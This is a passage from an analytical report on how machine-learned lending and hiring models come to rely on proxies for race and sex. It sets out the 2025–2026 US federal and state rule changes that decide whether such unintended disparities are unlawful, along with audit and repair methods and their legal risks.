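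Barocas and Selbst had told the EEOC about a similar mechanism in July 2015. They explained that if an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, a model trained on its decisions can learn to reject them too. Prejudice can also affect the performance reviews a model learns from. In their 2016 law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, they call the resulting discrimination an "unintentional emergent property" of the algorithm's use.

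### Audits of lending models in 2025 and 2026

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines lender data of a kind that outsiders rarely get to see. The data come from a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human intervention. The platform's model uses neither race nor gender. The study analyses 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, estimating borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses and their gender from their first names.

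Their test compares returns on loans to different groups, which should be about the same if a lender prices risk accurately. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Women paid too much for the risk they posed, and Black borrowers paid too little. Differences in the lender's target returns and in how borrowers shopped for loans did not explain the gaps.

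The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same inputs. The substitute overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The actual interest rates showed the same pattern. At a given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

This result doesn't rule out a proxy working against Black borrowers, because the postcode example produces the same pattern. The model in that example predicts an average default rate of 16.8% for B, where the actual rate is 20%, and 13.2% for A, where it is 10%. If both groups paid the same interest rate, approved borrowers from B would be less profitable than those from A. By a profit test, the lender would appear to favour B, even though it approves only a fifth of B and four-fifths of A. Coots and colleagues acknowledge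 that their profit test covers the pricing of loans rather than refusals. They don't claim to know why the model in their study misjudged risk, but they mention the possibility that groups differ in informal financial support, which lenders can't see.

The audit also shows that a model doesn't always reconstruct a missing trait in full. If the platform's inputs had fully revealed race and gender, adding them would have changed nothing. When the researchers added their estimates of both, approvals fell by three percentage points for Black applicants and rose by 1.5 points for women. The usual measure of accuracy, AUC, barely changed, going from 0.665 to 0.667. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid.

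Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, looked at approvals instead, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The models were Alcarva's own, not the lender's, and none used sensitive attributes. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and an impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792, but the ratio fell to 0.58. The more accurate model could have had the larger disparity because it was better at picking up stand-ins for sensitive attributes or because it was better at using true predictors. The impact ratio doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

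Some inputs also contain other people's earlier judgements. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) trained a model only on financial variables and reported that information about gender still leaked into its decisions. The borrower's credit limit was a dominant input and often influenced the decisions more than current financial activity did. A lender set that limit, so any bias in the lender's decision becomes part of the new model's data.

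*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on fair-lending compliance. Ten of them described reviewing a model's inputs one by one for protected traits and obvious stand-ins for them. Such a review would catch postcode, but it is much less likely to catch 30 harmless-looking variables that together stand in for a protected trait.

### Why courts seldom find purpose

Nobody at the lender in the example wanted postcode to have a weight of 0.06, so a plaintiff may find nobody who had the purpose that *Feeney* requires. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim against Workday, a hiring-software company, but allowed a disparate-impact claim to continue.

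Prince and Schwarcz accept the prevailing view that software cannot intend anything independently of people. They would allow a finding of intent if a person builds a discriminatory aim into the system, or at least keeps using it knowing that it discriminates. The second condition goes further than *Feeney*, under which knowledge is not enough.

An employer could also use machine learning to hide a discriminatory purpose, by searching for obscure variables that track race and basing its hiring rules on them. Barocas and Selbst consider this technically possible but not the main danger. Intentional discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way to hide it.

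A plaintiff could also rely on the cases about very close proxies. If a model's inputs identified group B with 95% accuracy, then 95% of the people it rejected would belong to B, much like the school-leaving year that excluded older tutors. But the Newport Beach council in *Pac. Shores* chose its criteria, so a court would have to extend that decision's footnote on proxy discrimination considerably to cover a pattern that nobody selected. *Hazen Paper* gives the defendant a good argument against that extension.

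### Disparate impact inside a model

A plaintiff who relies on disparate impact must first identify a specific practice that causes the disparity. That practice could be the model as a whole, its cut-off, its training target or a single input. Naming a single input is risky because inputs overlap. Suppose the lender also records each borrower's nearest bank branch, and everyone in postcode 1 uses the same branch. If an expert removes either postcode or branch and retrains the model, the model shifts the weight to the other input and the disparity stays the same. Testing each input separately would therefore suggest that neither causes the disparity, although together they cause all of it.

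Naming the whole model as the challenged practice avoids this difficulty. Title VII expressly allows a plaintiff to treat a decision-making process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis, which describes many trained models fairly well. Later in the case, however, it is harder to propose an alternative to an entire model than to a single variable.

Differences in raw approval rates do not prove that a model caused a disparity, because they may reflect real differences in creditworthiness. If the model has no group data, comparing applicants who are alike in everything the lender considered will always show no difference between groups, because the comparison also controls for the proxy. In postcode 1 the lender rejects A and B alike, and in postcode 2 it approves both. Coots and colleagues point out that an audit that adjusts for all of a model's inputs will correctly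 find that race has no additional effect. A better comparison is between the model's decisions and those the lender would have made without it, though the parties will disagree about what those would have been.

The hardest problem is the defence that the correlation is itself a business need. Barocas and Selbst distinguish discriminatory models that are "not good enough", because their data is faulty, from those that are "too good", because they have accurately captured an existing inequality. A plaintiff can attack the validity of the first kind or propose fixing it as a less discriminatory alternative, if someone can find the fault. The defence is much stronger for the second kind. Under the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, a statistically significant relationship with job performance counts as evidence that a test is valid, and machine learning is designed to find such relationships. Barocas and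 Selbst concluded in 2016 that Title VII would appear to "bless" the use of these models unless there was a practical way to show that the correlations were spurious.

Prince and Schwarcz reach a similar conclusion. By definition, a learned proxy helps to predict the target, so the firm will usually have little trouble defending it. They also see no obvious way for a plaintiff to find an alternative that predicts as well. Alcarva's results suggest that this is too pessimistic. Reweighing the training data raised one model's impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered its AUC by 1.1 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect ranking. Whether a US lender may use group data in that way is a separate legal question.

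The defence is also narrower in lending. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business objective that US courts have accepted as a justification for disparities in loan terms. They cite a 2008 Massachusetts case in which a federal court rejected an appeal to "market forces". Under that approach, a model has a legitimate target if it predicts default, but not if it predicts how much interest a borrower will tolerate before going elsewhere, however accurate it is. None of these cases involved an algorithm that set prices, though, so applying the approach to one is still a prediction about what courts would do.

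### Prediction for the wrong reason

The fullest reply to the business-need defence is *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017), a mock judicial opinion set in the animal city of the film *Zootopia*. The city's police department hires with a machine-learned model that doesn't use species but overwhelmingly selects carnivores. Nobody can explain why the model works.

Four officers represent the data. The two carnivores have performance ratings of 100 and 200, and the model gives both a score of 150. The two herbivores have ratings of 50 and 150, and the model gives both 100. Each score is the average rating for that kind of animal, so the scores correlate with performance, but they contain no more information than species alone. The herbivore rated 150 is a better officer than the carnivore rated 100, but the model gives the carnivore the higher score.

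The fictional court holds that once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer must explain why the model predicts performance, and showing a correlation is not enough. An employer may not hire by species merely because species predicts performance, so it should not be allowed to use a model that does the same thing by inferring species from home addresses. The court in *Manhart* reasoned similarly when it held that accurate statistics about women did not justify charging them higher pension contributions. The fictional court places the burden on the employer because the employer has the data and the model, and because a rule based on what the employer knew would reward employers for not investigating.

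The opinion is not binding, but it draws on a precedent in banking regulation. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said it would consider a variable in a credit-scoring system justified if the variable was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. In the example, postcode meets only the statistical requirement.

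People asked for explanations are good at inventing them. A lender could say that residents of postcode 1 have longer commutes and less secure jobs, which sounds reasonable but is false in the example. Comparing default rates within each group is a stricter check. Postcode would fail it, but the lender could keep using debt even if nobody could fully explain why debt mattered. Barocas and Selbst raise the opposite worry, that a requirement of strict necessity would all but end the use of data mining in hiring. A within-group test is less demanding, since a variable only has to improve predictions beyond what the trait alone provides.

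### What auditors can test

Auditors have several ways to look for a learned proxy. Applied to the postcode and debt models, most of them give identical answers.

| Test | Postcode model | Debt model | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one applicant's input | Decision flips | Decision flips | The input decided this case |
| Remove the input and retrain | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | The gap depended on this input |
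| Predict group from the input | Right for 80% of people | Right for 80% of people | The input carries information about group |
| Add group and retrain | Weight falls from 0.06 to 0 | Weight stays at 0.06 | Whether the input predicts anything apart from group |

An auditor can test a model by changing an input and comparing the decisions, much as the tutor did by sending iTutorGroup a second application. Switching an applicant's race does nothing if the model never receives race, so the auditor has to change the suspected proxies instead. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that divides a model's inputs into protected proxies and legitimate factors, neutralises the proxies and checks how the decision changes. The auditor needs only to submit applications and see the scores, so an outsider could use the method with the vendor's cooperation.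 But someone has to decide beforehand which inputs are proxies, and the method can miss any that are left out. It measures how much the model relies on those inputs, but does not establish what causes good performance in the world. The study treats a high result as a reason for human review, not as a finding of discrimination.

An experimenter can also submit two profiles that differ only in a name associated with a particular ethnic group. Researchers now use this method on language models too. In a 2020 essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination. Few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, and a model that ignores names may still respond to schools, addresses and gaps in employment.

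Removing a variable and retraining the model can give a plaintiff a less discriminatory alternative, as with "years at the current address" in the loan application. If the results don't change, that does not prove the variable was harmless, because another input may have replaced it, as the bank branch did. The auditor should then remove related variables together.

An auditor tests whether the inputs contain the trait by training a second model to predict it from them. In the example, guessing B for everyone in postcode 1 and A for everyone in postcode 2 is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls an input's ability to predict the trait "proxy capacity" and notes that practitioners often grade it as low, medium or high, without clear thresholds that work across demographic groups. A high grade means that a model could use the input as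 a proxy, but the model being audited may give it no weight.

An auditor can separate the stand-in from the true predictor only by adding the trait back to the model, for analysis rather than for decisions. This test applies Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Real variables will often fall between the two extremes. If a variable's weight drops from 0.06 to 0.03, for example, the auditor can report how much of the prediction depends on group, but not how much is acceptable. The test also requires data that lenders often lack, because US law prevents them from collecting protected traits from applicants for most loans other than mortgages. Coots and colleagues note that estimates based on names and addresses may substantially understate racial disparities.

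None of the four tests checks whether the training target is appropriate. The health-care program would have passed an accuracy check, since it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use this case to argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. To test the target, an auditor needs another measure of what the institution is trying to achieve. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* did this with health-care claims, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as possible targets. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify which target produced the least bias.

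## Statutes and agency rules that turn on intent or on effect

If an auditor adds data on group membership to a lender's model and the weight on postcode falls to zero, postcode was a learned proxy for group membership. Whether the lender has broken the law now depends on the state and the type of loan. Since 2025, Texas and several federal agencies have tied liability to intent. New Jersey, California and Illinois have adopted rules that can impose liability for unintended effects.

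### Intent in Texas

Section 552.056 of the Texas AI act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Under the next subsection, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate" (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025).

The words "by itself" leave statistics some role. A large gap in approval rates could support a case that also includes an incriminating email, much as effects can be evidence of purpose under *Feeney*. The limit also applies only "for purposes of this section", so a Dallas employer whose hiring model rejects far more Black applicants than white ones could still face a disparate-impact claim under Title VII.

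Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. He must give a company 60 days' notice and can't sue if, within that time, it fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. Many lenders will never face this process over discrimination, because a federally insured bank satisfies the act's section on discrimination if it complies with banking law. Insurers are exempt when other statutes on unfair discrimination cover them.

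A company also escapes liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing. This defence fits poorly with a charge of intentional discrimination, because a company usually knows what it intended without running a test. It might help a company whose employee had built in a bias without telling anyone. A company whose system had learned a proxy would rarely need the defence, because nobody had the required intent.

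### Federal agencies drop the effects test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing laws that include it. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies investigate and which of their own regulations they keep.

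In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the parts of its Title VI regulations that prohibited discriminatory effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, such as a police force that buys predictive software with a grant. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private plaintiffs from suing under the effects regulations, so the repeal mainly ended the department's own enforcement of them.

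In housing, HUD adopted the three-step test in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with a version that a federal court blocked, reinstated the original in 2023, and proposed deleting it in January 2026. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. HUD argues that its regulation therefore adds little, because judges must decide for themselves what the Fair Housing Act means. It maintained that deletion would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. Public comments closed on 13 February.

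The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law and polices credit discrimination by many lenders that aren't banks, followed in August. It announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims altogether. It will still sue over intentional discrimination in credit, including when a company hides its purpose behind a neutral policy. The FTC argues for abandoning disparate impact because the theory comes into play "only when there is no evidence of intentional discrimination", but such evidence is usually missing with a learned proxy.

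### What the credit rule now prohibits

The most detailed change concerns the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers credit cards, car loans and business loans as well as mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", its name for disparate-impact liability modelled on *Griggs*.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April and effective from 21 July, replaces this with a statement that the act does not provide for the effects test. Neutral criteria are unlawful only if they function as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. An audit can show that a criterion such as postcode functions as a proxy, but not that it was used with that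 intention.

This year the CFPB also changed the official comment on credit scoring by deleting a warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could fail the effects test. Under the comment, a scoring system still may not use any protected trait except age as a variable, or count an elderly applicant's age against them. The comment also still includes the statement that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". In the remaining text, the risk of discrimination comes from people who use their discretion alongside the score, such as an underwriter who overrides it.

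Other comments require a scoring system that uses age as a predictive factor to remain statistically sound. A lender can check this by comparing scores with actual delinquencies. The postcode model would do very well on this check, but the check would not reveal the proxy because it does not separate borrowers by group.

If the lender never notices the proxy, it is not liable under the new rule, because nobody designed or applied the weight on postcode in order to disadvantage group B.

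A lender that finds the proxy and keeps it is in a less certain position. The word "applied" matters here because a lender can apply a criterion it did not design. Much as under *Feeney*, the rule probably covers managers who keep a model because of whom it rejects, but not those who know whom it rejects and keep it for its accuracy.

An applicant could use the CFPB's explanation of the rule to argue that knowingly keeping a proxy is intentional. In a passage about punitive damages, the CFPB gives "purposeful" and "knowing" as examples of degrees of intentional conduct, and treats even reckless disregard for the law as a form of intentional behaviour. The argument would be hard to win, because the new comment requires an intention to advantage or disadvantage people, and knowing that a model does so is not the same as intending it.

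Statistics may still help prove disparate treatment. Trade groups asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical imbalance can't prove it alone, but the agency declined, saying that courts are better placed to judge such evidence. A court might therefore become suspicious of a criterion that picks out one group almost perfectly.

The CFPB also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to test their models, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Under Regulation B alone, this gives lenders a reason not to test, because a plaintiff might later use what they learn to show intent. Other laws give lenders reasons to test, but how strong those reasons are depends on what they lend for and where.

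### The dispute over the statute's words

The CFPB argues mainly from statutory text. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 decision that recognised disparate-impact claims in housing, the Supreme Court looked for language about the consequences of an action as well as the actor's state of mind. It found this in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Title VII and the age discrimination statute have a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect". The credit statute simply forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected trait.

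Opponents reply that *Griggs* used the words "on the basis of" to describe discriminatory effects, and that Congress passed the credit statute soon afterwards. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide and said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Congress also declined in 1995 and 1997 to pass bills that would have restricted the statute to intentional discrimination. The CFPB answers that committee reports are not law and that a bill's failure is weak evidence of what a statute means.

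Another part of *Inclusive Communities* is the difficult precedent for the CFPB. Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, forbids businesses to discriminate "because of" race and has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held that it allows disparate-impact claims. To explain this, the CFPB says the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. The exemptions in the credit statute, by contrast, all excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for a permitted reason.

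This distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on an exemption in section 805 that Congress added years after enacting the section, as the CFPB concedes in a footnote. Lower courts give limited guidance. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have held, without analysing the credit statute's text, that it allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two holdings on other grounds.

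Under *Loper Bright*, courts will decide the question for themselves. HUD concluded from this that an agency should delete its rule and leave the matter to judges. One commenter urged the CFPB to do the same, but the CFPB wrote its own reading of the statute into the regulation.

### Quotas and harms that nobody intends

A fear of quotas underlies the textual argument. The CFPB argues that if a lender can be liable for a disparity it didn't intend, it has a reason to watch applicants' race and adjust its policies until the disparity disappears. That would mean treating individuals differently because of race. The FTC goes further and describes racial balancing as the only reliable protection against a disparate-impact claim.

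Critics of the theory add that nearly every criterion affects some groups more than others. The FTC cites an offer by the law professor Gail Heriot, which nobody has claimed, to give $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification that mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. The criticism is fair for the first step of a disparate-impact case, but a plaintiff can't win on that step alone.

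The parties also disagree about how much the business-need defence protects a company. The FTC considers it weak in practice, because risk-averse employers act as though they didn't have it. Scholars of machine learning worry instead that the defence is almost automatic for a model trained to predict a legitimate outcome. Both could be right if companies often settle cases they would have won, but then the danger of quotas comes more from the cost of defending a claim than from the legal standard.

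The case for an effects test begins with the difficulty of finding anyone to blame. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations, warns that a modeller's choice of data can "bake in" earlier discrimination. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and a rejected applicant has no way to trace it. Commenters told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove with AI-driven credit models. The CFPB replied that intentional proxies remain unlawful and that disparate-impact liability could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. It called any lack of liability for neutral policies with unequal effects "a choice of Congress".

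The Innovation Council, whose members include the financial technology lenders Upstart and Block, described disparate-impact liability as a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination" in a comment that NFHA quotes.

NFHA also points out that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from the five decades in which the effects test applied to credit. Lenders changed practices such as how they treated non-taxable income or criminal records. According to NFHA, removing an unjustified barrier helps all borrowers without disadvantaging anyone, because a lender doesn't have to refuse one creditworthy applicant to approve another.

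That is convincing for a rule that excludes people needlessly, but less so for a model. If the lender in the earlier example removes postcode and has no other inputs, it will estimate everyone's risk at 15%. People in postcode 1 gain because their estimate falls from 18%, but people in postcode 2 might pay more interest because theirs rises from 12%. This isn't a quota, since the lender hasn't used anyone's race to make the change, but some borrowers lose by it.

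### Two suits against the credit rule

NFHA sued on 27 May 2026 in the federal court in Washington, together with Rise Economy, a California non-profit, and two companies that test lenders' models, BLDS and SolasAI. They argue that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB failed to justify it or follow the required procedures, and that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, had no lawful authority to issue it. The two companies also say they have lost work because lenders are cutting back on fair-lending tests. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but if that's true, some lenders began treating testing as optional before the rule took effect.

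The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. It challenges the rule's removal of the effects test, its narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and its restrictions on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

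If either set of plaintiffs wins, the old regulation could return without a court deciding what the statute means. A court could, for instance, set the new rule aside because the CFPB explained it badly.

### State rules that reach effects

New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted a disparate-impact rule that took effect in late 2025 and covers lending, housing and employment, among other fields. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block the rule, which it says pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions. Its lawyers call the rule "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

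California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law, including disparate impact, to software that makes or assists employment decisions. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait, so a variable can be a proxy even if nobody chose it for that correlation. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to a claim or a defence. Employers must also keep the system's data for four years. The regulations therefore give employers a reason to look for learned proxies, whereas Regulation B gives lenders no such reason.

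An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination on a protected ground, and from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". The zip-code ban is easy to understand but fairly easy to evade, because a model without zip codes can rely on an applicant's nearest bank branch or school instead. It is also somewhat unclear whether this ban depends on the employer's purpose. An employer that uses zip codes only to estimate commuting time might say that it isn't using them as a proxy for anything protected, even if they work as one. The ban on discriminatory effects is more useful against learned proxies because it does not depend on naming the variable.

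Colorado's 2024 AI act went furthest, defining algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential "impact" and requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of it. Foreseeability would have been enough to create a duty, although it doesn't establish purpose under *Feeney* or causation in the Second Circuit. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law centred on notices and explanations.

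The table compares how four provisions would apply to a model that relies on a learned proxy. In the last column, the company has discovered the proxy and kept it only because it improves predictions.

| Provision | Operative words | Proxy unnoticed | Proxy found and kept for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" | No violation | Probably no violation |
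| Regulation B, from July 2026 | "designed or applied with the intention" | No violation | Probably no violation |
| Fair Housing Act | "otherwise make unavailable" | Possible violation | Possible violation |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | "has the effect of" | Possible violation | Possible violation |

### Claims that remain without the agencies

A woman applying for a home loan can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, whatever HUD does with its regulation. The Act doesn't cover car loans, so if she asked the same lender for one, she would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or else rely on state law. American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that only intentional discrimination would now be enforced at the federal level. That is close to right as a forecast of what agencies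 will do, but too broad as a description of federal law.

Employment claims are less vulnerable to regulatory changes because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself in 1991. The executive branch has begun to question that provision too. The FTC cites a June 2026 opinion in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reasons that the government may not constitutionally coerce employers into adopting policies motivated by race. The opinion guides federal agencies, but judges don't have to follow it.

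Private claims cannot fully replace government enforcement when the cause is a learned proxy. An agency can demand a lender's model and data before it accuses anyone, but an applicant usually has only a refusal letter and must allege enough to survive a motion to dismiss before she can see the model. State investigators may fill part of the gap, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable.

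A later administration could also resume enforcement. The FTC's statement isn't binding, even on the FTC, and the credit statute allows most suits within five years of a violation. But the statute protects a lender that relied in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued in 2029 over a car loan it refused in 2026 would almost certainly raise that defence.

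## Correcting a learned disparity with an explicit adjustment

Suppose the lender in the postcode example decides to fix its model. The weight that made postcode a proxy for group was learned without anyone choosing it, but removing it is a deliberate decision, usually made after comparing the groups' approval rates. If liability depends only on intent, the repair can carry more legal risk than the original model did, because the person making it is thinking about race.

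The risk depends largely on where a developer uses group data. The developer can drop an input, search among similar models, use group data in training but not in prediction, or set a separate cut-off for each group.

### Dropping an input

Most of the people who described their repairs in *The Fair Lending Model* used "drop-one" analysis. The developer removes one input, retrains the model, and records how accuracy and the disparity change, then restores that input and tries the next. A former regulator said companies seldom go further.

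Drop-one is easy to run and explain, but it fails when inputs overlap, as postcode and nearest bank branch did. One engineer called it an "old school method" that no longer works.

Dropping an input also costs the lender money. With postcode as an input, the lender approves 1,000 people in postcode 2, of whom 120 default. Without it, everyone scores 15%, and 1,000 borrowers picked at random would produce 150 defaults. The 30 extra defaults are a real loss, even though postcode helped to avoid them only by sorting people into groups. Dropping heavy debt as an input would cause the same loss, but it would also discard information about individuals.

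### Searching among similar models

Training involves chance, so a different random split of the records can produce a model that is about as accurate but approves different people. A lender can therefore train many models and pick the one with the smallest gap between groups.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tested this on three public datasets covering lending, employment and mortgages. They repeatedly drew samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models of each type on each sample. The disparity often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest disparity might have reduced accuracy by about 5%.

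Critics of such searches object that they could go on for ever, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule:

b × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) ≤ c

Here c is the cost of training another model, and b is the value the developer places on a one-point reduction in the gap. Nobody can observe the expected reduction directly, so the method calculates an upper bound by multiplying the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat the best one so far by the most it could reduce the gap. If the best model has a gap of 10 points and the chance of beating it is at most 1%, the expected reduction is at most 0.1 points. In the experiments the bound held with 95% confidence, and a developer can check it after every model without weakening that guarantee.

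After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Training each model cost about $0.00004. Lenders' datasets are much larger, which raises the cost and probably makes the models more alike, so Hays and colleagues present their figures as an illustration of the method rather than a forecast for industry.

Some lenders already search this way. According to *The Fair Lending Model*, a few train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss in performance. One consultant described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another complained that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The fair-lending team usually only gives advice, and business executives make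 the decision.

### Using group data only in training

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a more precise correction in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The developer trains the model with the protected trait included, so that other inputs don't absorb its effect. When scoring applicants, the developer replaces each person's value for the trait with the average.

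In the postcode example, training with group data gives

estimated risk = 0.10 + 0 × x + 0.10 × g

where x is 1 for people in postcode 1, and g is 1 for members of group B. Half the borrowers belong to B, so the lender sets g to 0.5 for every applicant. The estimate becomes 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.15 for everyone. Postcode has lost its weight, and the lender must either treat all applicants alike or find an input that says something about them individually.

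Heavy debt would keep its weight of 0.06, because it predicts default within each group. The model would still score indebted borrowers at 18% and others at 12%, and approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Pope and Sydnor's method removes the effect of stand-ins for group membership, but it doesn't correct a disparity that arises because a true predictor is unevenly distributed between groups.

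Reweighing, which Alcarva used to raise a model's impact ratio, also needs group data only in training. Here the developer would weight each default in A by 1.5 and each default in B by 0.75, and slightly adjust the weights of repaid loans. Both groups then appear to default at 15%, and postcode again loses its weight in the model. But in the debt version of the example, reweighing also shrinks the difference between indebted and other borrowers from six points to about four. Because this weakens a true predictor, reweighing is harder to defend as a mere correction of the model.

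Many lenders avoid both methods. A lawyer at one institution told the interviewers that people in the industry don't think they can use demographics to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. Lenders often keep demographic data away from the modellers. A separate team runs the tests and may tell the modellers to change the model without saying what was wrong. One institution gives its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, for fear that 150 attempts would amount to a "backhanded way" of obtaining the demographic data.

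### Separate cut-offs

Group-specific cut-offs use the trait in each decision. The invented lender from the four-fifths example could set the maximum risk of default at 5% for white applicants and 8% for Hispanic applicants. It would then approve 60% of white applicants and 68% of Hispanic applicants, but it would lend to a Hispanic applicant with a 6% risk and reject a white applicant with the same risk.

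Such an adjustment is disparate treatment on any ordinary reading. In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to expressly forbid employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Separate cut-offs for different groups can make decisions more accurate. Coots and colleagues found that a lending platform's inputs led a model to overestimate women's risk, so a more lenient cut-off for women could have corrected the error. But in *Manhart*, the Supreme Court rejected accuracy as a justification for treating individuals differently by sex, and its reasoning contains no exception for a lender or employer that wants to help the disadvantaged group.

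### *Ricci* and the timing of a repair

The main precedent on the other repairs is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Black candidates passed at less than 60% of the white rate, and none scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and discarded the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen of them white and one Hispanic, sued.

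The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that the city had committed disparate treatment by rejecting the results because of the race of the successful candidates, whatever its motive. Under Title VII, an employer may do that only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise face disparate-impact liability. Besides the disparity itself, the city needed strong evidence that the examinations were not related to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

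The majority added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A developer who compares 60 candidate models before launch seems to be doing this. An employer that scores its applicants, sees who ranked highest, and then rescores them with a different model seems closer to what New Haven did.

Replacing a model already in use, but only for future applicants, falls between these cases. The firefighters had studied for months for an exam whose results the city then discarded. A person who has not yet applied for a loan has no result to lose, though someone who would have qualified under the old model might still complain.

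### The admissions decision and the scholarly debate

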